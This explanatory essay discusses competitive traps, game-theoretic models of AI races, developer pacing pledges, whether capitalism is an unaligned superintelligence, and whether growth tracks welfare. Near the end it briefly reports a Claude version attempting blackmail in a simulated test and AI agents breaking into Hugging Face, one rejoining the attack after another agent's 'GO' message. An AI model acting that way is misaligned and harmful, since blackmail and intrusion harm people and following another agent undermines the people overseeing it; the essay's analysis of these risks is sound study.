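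Alexander accepts that competition has not ruined everything. He credits spare resources, physical limits, coordination, and companies' need to please customers and workers. A coffee plantation can't sell undrinkable coffee, for example, though it may use a pesticide that harms customers without their knowledge. He fears that technology will weaken these restraints by giving competitors new things to sacrifice. But technology can also strengthen them. A cheap sensor that showed who was polluting the lake would make any of the agreements above easier to enforce.

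### Could any other goal survive?

Alexander and Nick Land agree that unrestrained competition would eventually strip away whatever doesn't help competitors win, but they disagree about whether that is bad. Alexander cares about art, science, love, philosophy and consciousness, and sees no value in an intelligence that has given them all up to grow faster. Land thinks people should stop resisting this process.

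In the blog post *Against Orthogonality*, Land attacks the thesis, associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Some goals, such as surviving, gathering resources and becoming more intelligent, are useful whatever a system's final goal is. Land argues that these are the only real goals. He claims that nature has never produced any other goal except by exaggerating one of these, and that an intelligence that uses itself only to improve itself will beat one that pursues anything else.

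However, an intelligence with another goal could postpone pursuing it. A machine whose goal was to make paperclips, the standard example in this debate, could spend centuries gathering power as Land's self-improver would, then make paperclips once it had no rivals left. Land's defenders can answer that keeping a goal in reserve is a disadvantage, and that the goal might change as the system rewrites itself.

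It isn't clear that diverting a few resources from growth would be fatal. Suppose one AI reinvests everything and grows 10 percent a year, while another devotes a little to art and grows 9.9 percent. The second would take about 760 years to fall to half the size of the first, and by then both would have grown more than 10^31-fold. They would run out of resources long before that. Land's argument is stronger if a slightly larger system can destroy a smaller one.

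Whether other goals can survive is a question of fact, though nobody can yet test it on systems this powerful. Even if Land is right that they can't, whether an intelligence whose only goal is to grow is worth having is a separate question of value. Alexander would still have no reason to welcome the outcome, and he would have a stronger reason to prevent the competition.

### A model of an AI race

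Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled the trap mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each of n teams has an ability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The e stands for enmity, and when it is 1, a team minds a rival's safe victory as much as a disaster.

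Suppose everyone's ability is public, and the best team leads the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ to overtake, and its expected payoff would be roughly the same number. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is (1 − e)s, where e is the level of enmity between the teams. So the leader is secure as long as s is no higher than Δ/e. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (e = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster.

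Extra rivals make a narrow lead more likely, since the average gap between the best two of n teams is μ/(n + 1). The chance of disaster for μ = 4 and full enmity is as follows.

| What each team knows | 2 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, not even its own | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own ability | 8% | 33% |
| Everyone's ability | 23% | 45% |

Information raises the risk here because it lets a team see when a rival is close behind, and the team then cuts safety to stay ahead.

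More rivals don't always increase the danger. If enmity (e) falls to 0.05 and each team knows only its own ability, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from about 2 percent to less than 0.1 percent, because the best of five teams is probably good enough to win without cutting corners. Reducing enmity also helps directly. When two teams know each other's abilities, halving e from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk from 23 to 12 percent. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the model to study a promise by developers to share extreme profits, which should make losing less painful.

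Later models relax the assumption of a single race with a single choice. In Han and colleagues' *To regulate or not* (2019), development takes many rounds, and unsafe developers move faster but risk a disaster that hits only themselves. A careful developer can then win when a disaster ruins its careless rival, but it couldn't win this way if the disaster ruined everyone.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes two newer results. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed, which supports the original finding about rivals. Fudenberg and Koh modelled two firms that keep choosing how fast to advance. In their model, hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain, almost the opposite of Armstrong's result, probably because firms in a continuing race can respond to a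 rival that speeds up only if they notice it.

Theorists also disagree about whether a large enough danger would stop a race. Fudenberg and Koh find that high risk rules out perpetual racing, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that competitors race however large the catastrophe is. If a rival is going to deploy its system anyway, a company that holds back faces the same catastrophe, so only the prize affects its decision. That reasoning fails if the company's own speed adds to the danger or makes its rival hurry.

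*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work, is not in a country's own interest. Suppose racing raises a country's chance of being first from 40 to 60 percent, but raises the chance of a disaster for everyone from 5 to 30 percent. Its chance of winning without a disaster rises from 38 to 42 percent, so a country that cares only about winning should race. But if the country values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's at 0.5 and a disaster at 0, holding back is worth 0.67 and racing 0.56. People who agree on every probability can therefore still disagree about racing if they disagree about how bad losing would be.

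### "If we stop, they won't"

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models. It dropped the unilateral commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. A fish farmer who sees no point in running the only filter on a shared lake reasons the same way. The argument may be correct, but any company can make it, including those that would have raced anyway.

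By September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) warned that a commercial race to the bottom could make AI's risks worse. According to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, and SpaceX's head, Elon Musk, responded favourably. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But by then Anthropic had slowed down somewhat on its own. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had stopped general releases of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026)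 reports a delay in training.

So competition doesn't dictate everything a company does. But Karpf describes Anthropic as currently winning the race, and in Armstrong's model a leader with a comfortable margin is the one who should be able to act safely. Anthropic's restraint is therefore weak evidence of what it would do in second place. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that the players to worry about are the ones who are losing.

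Amodei also describes a "race to the top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, competition for staff pushes companies to adopt safety practices, but only those that job candidates can see and care about. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic also has to race toward superintelligence to set this example, which encourages others to race too.

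Governments make similar arguments. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that the Trump administration opposes regulation by citing the risk of losing ground to competitors, and warns that officials who can't accept second place might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. At the end of September, six AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that the president refused to cooperate with China on AI safety despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping, although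 Amodei credits the White House with setting up a hotline with China for AI incidents.

### The King of the Lake

In the FAQ, the fish farmers escape the trap when Steve, the first to disconnect his filter, declares himself King of the Lake and threatens anyone who pollutes. Effective accelerationists reply that a king is more dangerous than the pollution. They fear world government and warn that corruption at the top of a hierarchy spreads downward, and both concerns apply to a king.

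The worse the trap, the more a ruler can take before people would prefer to be without one. With every filter running, Steve could take $699 a month from each farm and still leave each farmer $1 better off than in the trap. A king also faces competition, because he needs generals and officials to stay loyal and may have to reward them at everyone else's expense.

Alexander admits that using a central authority to escape every trap risks a Stalin. Yet he ends by hoping for a superintelligence with human values that would tend the universe like a gardener and permanently suppress all rivals. E/acc's objection is very strong against this proposal, because nobody could correct the superintelligence's values if they were slightly wrong.

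Authorities can also fail. The FAQ blames the collapse of the cod fishery off Newfoundland on resistance to government regulation. But Canada had controlled most of those waters since 1977 and set catch limits every year. Its scientists overestimated the stock, politicians were reluctant to put fishermen out of work, and by 1992 the government had to close the fishery.

The disagreement depends partly on facts, such as how often authorities of a given strength abuse their power and how likely an AI race is to end in disaster. But someone could accept all of Alexander's estimates and still side with e/acc if they thought permanent tyranny was nearly as bad as extinction, though they would probably side with Alexander if they thought people could eventually recover from a tyranny.

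There are usually options between a king and no rules at all. An inspector who can fine a farm $300 has far less power than Steve. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, collected cases in which people managed without even that much outside authority. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she describes Alanya, a Turkish port where about a hundred fishermen had been fighting over the best spots. After a decade of trial and error, they listed the fishing sites, spaced them so that nets wouldn't block each other, and drew lots for them each September. Every day each boat moved one site along, so everyone got a turn at the good ones. A fisherman whose turn it was at a good site would want to be there, and would immediately notice anyone else using it.

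Ostrom found that lasting arrangements tend to have clear membership, rules made by the users, members who watch each other, and penalties that start small and rise for repeat offenders. The threat of these penalties is believable because carrying them out hurts the cheat without wrecking the lake. She also recorded failures, such as Bodrum, on Turkey's Aegean coast, where larger boats and newcomers arrived and the fishermen never agreed on rules.

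Advanced AI meets some of these conditions. A handful of companies is easier to organize than a hundred fishermen. But the fishermen suffered from overfishing themselves, while much of the harm from AI would fall on people outside the companies. The fishermen could also tolerate ten years of mistakes, and no court was likely to treat their rota as an illegal cartel. They could see when a nearby boat was in the wrong place, but companies can't observe each other's training runs in the same way. Embedded evaluators, outsiders with the same access as employees, could make training runs more visible. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with them and that the White House accord recommends similar steps. But because the accord is voluntary, a company would not be fined for dismissing its evaluators.

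## Is capitalism already an unaligned superintelligence?

Scott Alexander uses Moloch as a metaphor. Other writers seem to speak more literally when they say that companies or markets are already artificial intelligences that pursue money whether or not this is good for people. If they are right, e/acc wants to speed up a superintelligence that nobody has aligned. But they mean very different things by the comparison, and most of them don't say that capitalism thinks.

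### Slow AIs and old monsters

The statistician Cosma Shalizi made an early version of the comparison in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010). He argued that the Singularity had already happened, in the industrial revolution, and was over by the end of 1918. In his account, technology had grown exponentially and unpredictably, and people had built vast systems for processing information, namely markets and bureaucracies. He thought these systems kept drawing in more of the world and treated people as disposable. But he rejected the word "purpose" as too human and called the systems "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence, yet ceaselessly calculating".

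In *Dude, you broke the future!*, the novelist Charles Stross (2018) compared AI with companies instead of markets, calling companies "very old, very slow AIs". A company is artificial, the law treats it as a person, and it can replace its employees much as a body replaces its cells. Whether it sells beer or life insurance, it needs revenue to avoid going bust or being bought by a larger company. Stross compared this to how AIs with different final goals might all seek resources. He wanted to use the history of companies to predict how AI would behave.

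Another science fiction writer, Ted Chiang (2017), used the comparison in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* to explain why people fear AI. Elon Musk had described an AI that picks strawberries and ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang thought this sounded like a technology start-up, and concluded that Silicon Valley had created "a devil in their own image". Musk's imagined AI lacks what Chiang calls insight, the ability to step back and ask whether its plan is a good idea. People who run companies have insight, but he argues that capitalism doesn't reward them for using it.

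In *Behold the AI shoggoth*, Farrell and Shalizi (2023) responded to an internet joke that portrayed language models as shoggoths, the shapeless monsters of an H.P. Lovecraft novel. In a passage quoted by DeLong in *Þe Music to þe Zombie Dance of Human Society Changes Its Key*, they reply that people have lived among shoggoths for centuries, including markets, bureaucracy and even electoral democracy. All three simplify information. A price leaves out most of what buyers and sellers know, and an election reduces millions of opinions to a list of winners. Sahay (2026), in *Seven Kings (with Henry Farrell)*, compares this to a JPEG, an image file that leaves out detail to save space.

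The two later joined the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans to write *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), which argues that language models aren't intelligent agents. In their view, a model is a new way for people to use information that others have gathered, so it belongs with libraries, markets and bureaucracies. Someone who asks a chatbot how to mend a tap, for example, is drawing on what many plumbers and hobbyists have written. The paper doesn't claim that markets are intelligent agents either, so citing it as evidence that capitalism is a superintelligence is a misreading.

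### Land's literal version

Nick Land comes closest to making the claim literally. In "Machinic Desire" (1993), he described capitalism's history as an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence that has to build itself out of its enemy's resources. In the more technical "Teleoplexy" (2014), he suggests that capital already evaluates itself through prices, and he imagines it eventually finding the prices that best fund its own automation and self-improvement, until it escapes in an intelligence explosion. Non.copyriot's *Nick Land`s Teleoplexia and Capital* explains that this artificial intelligence exists within capital's own processes. On that reading, an AI company is only one place where capital, which is much older, is improving itself.

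This is why Land dismisses people who want the technology without the capitalism. When Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams proposed a left-wing accelerationism in 2013, Land called their distinction between technology and capitalism "wholly artificial". But the Soviet Union industrialized quickly without private capital, and much early computing depended on the military. Capitalism may be the best system for developing technology without the two being a single process.

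*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* borrows Land's idea but locates the intelligence in civilization, a "meta-meta-organism" made up of companies, states and other groups. Land treats capital as alien to people, while in the Notes it serves a larger body that includes them. For Stross the superintelligence is a company, for Land it is capital, and for Jezos and bayeslord it is a whole civilization organized by markets. Evidence about one of these may not apply to the others.

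### When is a group an agent?

Capitalism would have to be an agent to be an unaligned superintelligence in the full sense. According to the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit in *Group Agency* (2011), an agent has something like beliefs and goals, and acts on its beliefs to achieve its goals. A group can meet these conditions if it has a way of keeping its judgments consistent, which is difficult.

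Suppose three directors have to decide whether to launch a drug, and their company launches a drug only if it is both safe and profitable.

| Director | Is it safe? | Is it profitable? | Launch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority is inconsistent even though each director is consistent, because it accepts both reasons for launching the drug but rejects the launch. The company can avoid this by voting only on safety and profit and letting those votes decide the launch. It will then launch a drug that two of its three directors would have rejected. List and Pettit conclude that such a group has a mind of its own, in the modest sense that nobody can work out its view on a question just by asking its members about that question.

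So a well-organized company can be an agent. Kuipers (2012) reached a similar conclusion from computer science, describing corporations as artificial creatures that already take part in society as intelligent agents.

Markets don't fit the definition nearly as well. They do have something like consistent beliefs. If a share costs $10 in London and $11 in New York, traders will buy it in London and sell it in New York until the gap closes. But the buyer and the seller of a ton of wheat want opposite things, and no procedure combines their aims into a goal for the market. 421's *Nick Land* quotes Land himself writing that capital is "essentially capitals, at war". He could answer that evolution is also a war and still produced intelligence, but evolution produced intelligent animals without becoming intelligent itself.

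*The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, a scholarly article on Land's philosophy, finds that he is perceptive about real trends in capitalism but that his contradictions give good reason to doubt that capital has become independent of human minds. Farrell and Shalizi are blunter in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), where they cite Land and dismiss stories about markets that suddenly become self-aware. Compact's *Reification and the Consciousness of the Tech Bro* praises Farrell and Shalizi for showing that what looks like the birth of a god is people dealing with each other through complicated systems.

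A market can be an optimization process without being an agent, and it can be unaligned in the sense that it rewards profit even where profit and welfare diverge. This weaker claim is plausible and is enough for most of the practical arguments. But it gives no reason to expect a market to form a plan, hide it from regulators and carry it out, as some companies have done.

### How capable are companies?

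The word "superintelligence" raises a separate difficulty. *Superintelligence 5* summarizes the three forms Nick Bostrom described in 2014. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system across many very general fields.

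AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* finds that companies come closest to collective superintelligence. But Bostrom defined that form relative to what exists today, so the present world economy can't qualify, because it would have to vastly outperform itself. By Stone Age standards, modern humanity might nearly qualify. The definition therefore does little to settle whether capitalism is a superintelligence, and comparing what markets, companies and AI systems can do is more useful.

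| | Market | Company | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Quick to change prices, slow to build things | No faster than its staff at work they can't divide | Faster than people at many tasks |
| Goal | None of its own | Mainly profit, though staff have other aims | Whatever its training and instructions produce |
| Planning | Only by the people and companies in it | Yes | Yes |
| Rewriting itself | Through new laws, contracts and companies | Can reorganize but can't redesign its staff | Can help to build its successor |
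| Need for human workers | Very high | Very high | Mostly for chips, electricity and data centres |

The best-known critique of the analogy is Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about superintelligence, compares companies with a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. He grants that companies are superhuman at work that many people can share, such as designing an airliner, which no single engineer could do as well as Boeing. But he thinks that if Microsoft had entered a Go tournament in 2010, it could have done little better than choose its best player. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves over the internet.

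A rough calculation shows why the difference matters. Suppose a project takes one person ten years, and nine of those years are work that others can share. A company with 1,000 equally skilled employees finishes in just over a year, and one with 100,000 would still need more than a year. A machine that thinks 100 times as fast as a person finishes in about five weeks, if it doesn't have to wait for experiments.

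Companies are also poor at improving their own intelligence. They can train people and rearrange departments, but they can't copy their best engineer or redesign a manager's brain. Yudkowsky points out that very few have even tried internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a project will finish on time. He suspects the results would embarrass managers. This helps explain why companies have existed for centuries without an intelligence explosion, and why their history offers little reassurance about an AI that can work on its own design.

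*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* argues that organizations should count as intelligent because they have preferences and a lot of power to satisfy them. It reports an objection from the AI risk researcher Luke Muehlhauser that organizations are less versatile than humans. That objection seems weaker than Yudkowsky's, because a large company employs chemists, lawyers and salespeople and can therefore do many things that no single person can.

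Yudkowsky's most important point is that a company consists of people with goals of their own. They have families and fear prison, so they may refuse to do something profitable. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, the shareholders might gain, but the employee who arranged it would bear most of the risk. He admits that some companies, such as tobacco firms, have behaved psychopathically toward the rest of the world, so a company can evidently do great harm as long as most of it falls on people outside it.

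Yudkowsky's comparison assumes that humans do a company's thinking, which is becoming less true. A company can copy an AI worker thousands of times and run it day and night. If Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research, as the company estimates, at least one company can partly redesign the minds that do its work. The analogy was weak when Stross and Chiang proposed it, but gets stronger as machines do more of companies' thinking.

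### Can capitalism disprove the danger of AI?

Scott Alexander replied to Chiang in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) on his blog, Slate Star Codex. He agreed that superintelligent AIs, like companies, would be non-human optimizers, and so would have some of the same faults. But he thought Chiang's conclusion was bizarre, like deciding that fusion power plants are impossible because they would resemble stars.

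Alexander also rejected Chiang's psychological explanation. The theory of AI risk came mainly from Yudkowsky and from Bostrom, who worked at Oxford. Silicon Valley's billionaires took it up later. Alexander added that anyone can find this sort of resemblance between almost any belief and the people who hold it.

Chiang's account of companies also weakens his argument about insight. He finds it odd that a machine clever enough to take over the world would never wonder whether it should. According to Slate Star Codex, Facebook's employees know that users value time with their friends offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. An AI could likewise understand exactly what people want and not care, so Chiang's account of companies, if right, is a reason to worry about AI.

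Some of Alexander's readers objected that Chiang was really writing about capitalism and only using AI to introduce it. They were partly right, since Chiang's worry about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon doesn't depend on whether superintelligence is dangerous. But Chiang also wrote that fears of superintelligence were probably sincere and that this "doesn't mean they reflect a real threat", so Alexander was responding to an argument Chiang had made.

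### Three lessons from the same comparison

Critics of capitalism usually conclude that laws should restrain AI as they already restrain companies. Stross credits regulation with making cars safer. Turn signals and brakes on all four wheels were optional in the 1930s, and seat belts still weren't standard in the 1950s. But he also says regulation can fail. Regulators often come from the industry they regulate, because few other people understand it, and they may go on helping their former colleagues. They can also be too slow. When European rules on website cookies took effect in 2011, companies already had plenty of other ways to track people.

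Both problems are likely to be worse with AI, because it changes faster than cars and few people outside the industry understand it well. The lesson also carries over only partly, because laws restrain a company largely by threatening the people in it with fines or prison, and an AI has no such fears unless its developers manage to create them. The comparison supports strict rules for the companies that build and use AI, but it doesn't show that similar rules would work on the AI itself.

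Effective accelerationists can draw the opposite lesson, because if capitalism is already a superhuman intelligence, people have lived with one for centuries and become much richer. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* makes a similar case, calling corporations sociopaths that have done great damage but also been a great force for good. Yudkowsky considers this sort of reasoning a fallacy, because a precedent for something doesn't make every later version of it harmless.

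The British East India Company is one of the less comforting precedents. By the early nineteenth century, it had an army of about 200,000 men and ruled much of India. It had kept collecting taxes in Bengal during the famine of 1769–70, which killed millions. Parliament began regulating the company in 1773, but the British government didn't take over its Indian territories until 1858. An accelerationist could fairly reply that the company had a state monopoly and powers of government, so its record counts against those more than against free markets. But the accelerationist would then be conceding that a superhuman optimizer is safe to live with only under certain conditions.

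A third group of writers thinks AI could remove those conditions. Companies need people as workers and customers, which gives people some power over them. In *Ascended Economy?* (Slate Star Codex, 2016), Alexander imagined automated companies that trade mainly with one another and keep growing without needing people. If that is possible, the good record of the past two centuries came partly from companies needing people, and AI would end that need.

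### Storybooks that act

Shalizi and Farrell published their latest version of the argument in *The Economist* on 28 October 2026 and reposted it in November. By then AI agents had solved major open problems in mathematics and broken into other people's computers, which counted against the view that language models only repeat what they have read. In *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, Shalizi and Farrell (2026) reject both that view and the idea that AI is becoming a god.

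Farrell and Shalizi base their explanation of language models on two books. In 1959, the historian Jacques Barzun distinguished between intelligence, which belongs to living people, and intellect, the organized knowledge that people leave behind in writing. A year later, Albert Lord described illiterate Yugoslav singers who could perform epics lasting many hours. The singers had learned stock characters, phrases and situations, which they combined afresh each time instead of reciting memorized words. Farrell and Shalizi think a language model does something similar with almost everything people have written, including mathematics and computer code.

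Farrell (2026), in *Agentic AI is myth set in motion*, explains how such a model can act. Developers connect it to ordinary computer programs, which carry out its instructions and report the results. The model continues the story from there. It can try a step in a proof and, if a checking program rejects it, try another.

The two also use this account to explain why agents misbehave. After a version of Claude tried to blackmail people in a simulated test, Anthropic traced the behaviour to internet stories about evil AIs. During an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, one agent appeared to stop when it realized what it was taking part in. It rejoined after it saw another agent's message, "GO", with a six-minute deadline.

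This is a persuasive description of where a model's knowledge comes from. It is less convincing as a complete account of what agents do, because developers also reward models for solving problems, and that training could produce habits that aren't in any text. It makes little difference to the people who run Hugging Face's servers whether the attacker wants to break in or is playing a character who does.

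The difference matters more for deciding what to do. If AI is a technology as markets are, then people use it on each other, and the main task is to govern those people. Farrell and colleagues took roughly this view in 2025, when a person usually read a model's answer before it had any effect. The view is harder to apply when AI agents give each other orders.

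## Does economic growth track human welfare?

A market can serve people well without being able to think. In his manifesto, Andreessen describes innovation in a market system as "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio". The ratio comes from William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep about 2 percent of the value they create.

Nordhaus published the estimate in 2004, using data on American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001. He looked for the profits that firms earn from innovation beyond a normal return on their capital. These profits would rise with productivity if innovators kept most of the gains, but most of the gains would go to customers if rivals soon copied the innovators and prices fell. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a short summary of the paper, puts the innovators' share at 2.2 percent. They capture about 7 percent of the gain at first, and this income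 then shrinks by about 20 percent a year.

Suppose an invention saves society $100 million every year from now on. The inventor gets $7 million in the first year, $5.6 million in the second and less than $1 million in the tenth. The inventor's share of the total is 2.2 percent if we discount future money at 9 percent a year, and 0.9 percent if we discount it at 3 percent. The exact share is therefore uncertain, but it is small either way. Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, added estimates for major industries and reached the same conclusion.

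Investors often expect innovators to keep far more than 2.2 percent of the benefits they create. Nordhaus calculated that the $6 trillion new-economy companies gained in value between 1995 and 2000 would be roughly explained if they could capture 90 percent of those benefits. Many of those companies soon collapsed. But 2.2 percent is an average over half a century, and a company that rivals can't easily copy may keep much more.

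The estimate also leaves out harm. If a product earns its maker $2, benefits customers by $98 and does $150 of damage to other people, the ratio is still about 50:1, but society is $50 worse off. Nordhaus later worked with Muller and Mendelsohn to measure some of this damage. In *Environmental Accounting for Pollution in the United States Economy*, they found that air pollution from several industries, including oil-fired power and stone quarrying, did more damage than the industries added to the economy. For coal-fired power, the largest source, the damage was between 0.8 and 5.6 times the value added, depending on assumptions about health and climate. The figures mean that the plants polluted more than they would have if they had to pay for the damage, but the three economists warn against concluding that these industries should close.

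The damage across all industries was about $185 billion a year, less than 2 percent of American output at the time. Climate change adds to that total. *Incorporating Air and Water Pollution into the National Income and Product Accounts* estimates the damage from American carbon dioxide emissions in 2020 at $1.12 trillion, or about 5 percent of output. So innovation has probably benefited other people a great deal on average, but the average doesn't show whether a particular technology does.

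### What the welfare theorem proves

Economists have an exact version of the claim that markets serve people, called the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics. Kenneth Arrow and Gerard Debreu proved it in a general form in 1951. According to the theorem, a competitive market reaches an outcome that is Pareto efficient, which means that nobody can become better off without somebody else becoming worse off. It requires four main conditions:

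- Everything people care about has a price, including clean air and insurance against future events.
- No buyer or seller is large enough to influence prices.
- Buyers know what they are getting.
- People care only about what they themselves consume, and always want a little more of something.

To prove this, suppose some other arrangement made Ann better off and nobody worse off. Ann's new basket of goods must cost more than she can afford, or she would have bought it already. Everybody else's new basket must cost at least as much as their present one, since otherwise they could have bought it and had money left for something more. So the new arrangement costs more than everybody's combined income. But firms are already making as much profit as they can at these prices, so the economy can't produce anything worth more than that, and the new arrangement is impossible.

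If smoke from a factory harms Ann, the first step fails. She might happily pay for cleaner air, but nobody sells it.

An efficient outcome can be terrible. If one person owns nearly everything and the rest are starving, the outcome is still efficient as long as feeding them would make the owner worse off. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) describes a second theorem that partly addresses this problem. Under further conditions, a society can reach any efficient outcome by first redistributing wealth and then leaving the rest to markets. The theorem assumes that redistribution wastes nothing, which is rarely true of real taxes, but it means that believing markets are efficient is no reason to oppose redistribution.

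The first theorem also fits Andreessen's argument poorly because it takes the available technology as given. It assumes that nobody can influence prices, which rules out the temporary monopolies that, in Schumpeter's view, pay for invention.

### Votes that cost money

*Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (McAllester, 2026) compares purchases to votes on what the economy should produce. Rich people have more votes, although poor people's needs are usually more pressing.

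Suppose a pharmacy has one dose of a drug. A labourer who earns $1,000 a year would pay $100 for it to save a child's sight, and a banker who earns $1 million would pay $500 to cure a mild rash. The banker gets the drug because $500 is the higher offer. If an extra 1 percent of income matters equally to everybody, the drug is worth about 200 times as much to the labourer.

In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen argued that something similar happened in Bengal in 1943, when two to three million people died. In his account, Bengal had only slightly less food than usual, but wartime spending pushed the price of rice beyond what rural labourers could pay. Other historians think the harvest was much worse than Sen believed. Even so, people with money could buy rice, and landless labourers were among the most likely to starve.

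McAllester suggests that prices would reflect what people value more accurately if everybody had the same basic income. Equal incomes would do serious economic harm today by removing much of the reason to work, but he is describing an economy in which machines do all the work. Andreessen opposes a universal basic income even in an economy with advanced AI, because he thinks it would turn people into "zoo animals". But he accepts welfare programmes, so he evidently doesn't think purchasing power should decide everything.

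### Longer lives and higher incomes

Andreessen also believes that "everything good is downstream of growth", and the long record gives him a lot of support. Life expectancy worldwide was about 32 years in 1900 and is now about 73. The number of people living on less than $3 a day, adjusted for prices, fell from about 2.3 billion in 1990 to a little over 800 million in the mid-2020s, although the world's population grew by almost 3 billion.

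Jones and Klenow (2010), in *Beyond GDP?*, tried to measure how closely income tracks welfare. They imagined somebody who is about to live as a random person in some country, without knowing whether they will be rich or poor or how long they will live. They then asked what fraction of American consumption would make a random life in the United States equally attractive. In the simplest version of their method, the value of a life is

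U = e × (ū + log c + v(ℓ) − σ²/2)

Here e is life expectancy, c is average consumption, v(ℓ) is the value of leisure, and σ² measures inequality in consumption. The constant ū sets how much a year of life is worth apart from what a person consumes. The logarithm means that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount.

The table gives their results for six countries as a percentage of the American level. Most of the surveys date from the 2000s, though South Africa's is from 1993.

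| Country | Income | Welfare | Life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 100 | 100 | 77 |
| France | 67 | 92 | 80 |
| Russia | 37 | 21 | 67 |
| Mexico | 29 | 22 | 74 |
| South Africa | 16 | 7 | 61 |
| China | 10 | 6 | 72 |

France does much better on welfare than on income because its people live longer, share consumption more equally and work fewer hours than Americans (535 a year per person, compared with 877). Across 13 countries, income and welfare have a correlation of 0.98, so income is a very good way to tell rich countries from poor ones. But the two measures typically differ by about 35 percent, which makes income much less useful for comparing countries with similar incomes.

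Income growth also understated progress. In the seven countries with surveys from the 1980s or early 1990s and again from the mid-2000s, welfare grew faster than income (3.1 percent a year versus 2.1 percent), mainly because people were living longer. In the United States, longer working hours and rising inequality reduced welfare growth by 0.42 percentage points a year, but longer lives more than made up for this. Jones and Klenow leave out illness short of death, the natural environment, public safety and political freedom, so their measure is a proxy, though a better one than GDP.

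They also don't show that growth caused the longer lives. The demographer Samuel Preston estimated in 1975 that rising incomes explained only 10 to 25 percent of the gain in life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s. Most of the rest came from things such as vaccines, antibiotics and insecticides, which poor countries could use without first becoming rich. These are technologies, as an accelerationist can fairly point out, but governments and international agencies paid for much of the work of delivering them, as in the campaign that wiped out smallpox.

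Growth can also continue while lives get shorter. American life expectancy fell from 78.9 years in 2014 to 78.6 in 2017, although the economy grew every year. One major cause was the opioid overdose epidemic, which began with heavily marketed and very profitable prescription painkillers.

### Does more money make people happier?

Another way to measure welfare is to ask people how they feel. In *Does Economic Growth Improve the Human Lot?* (1974), the economist Richard Easterlin found that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, but that Americans as a whole became no happier between 1946 and 1970 as the country grew richer. One explanation is that people compare themselves with their neighbours, so a pay rise makes them happier if it puts them ahead, but not if everyone gets one.

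Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged Easterlin's view in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being* (2008), using surveys from many more countries. People in richer countries were clearly more satisfied with their lives, and the gap was about as large as comparisons between rich and poor people in the same country would predict. If only relative income mattered, there should have been little difference between countries. Japan had seemed to confirm his view, but Stevenson and Wolfers found that changes in the survey questions had hidden a rise in satisfaction. They agreed, however, that Americans had not become happier.

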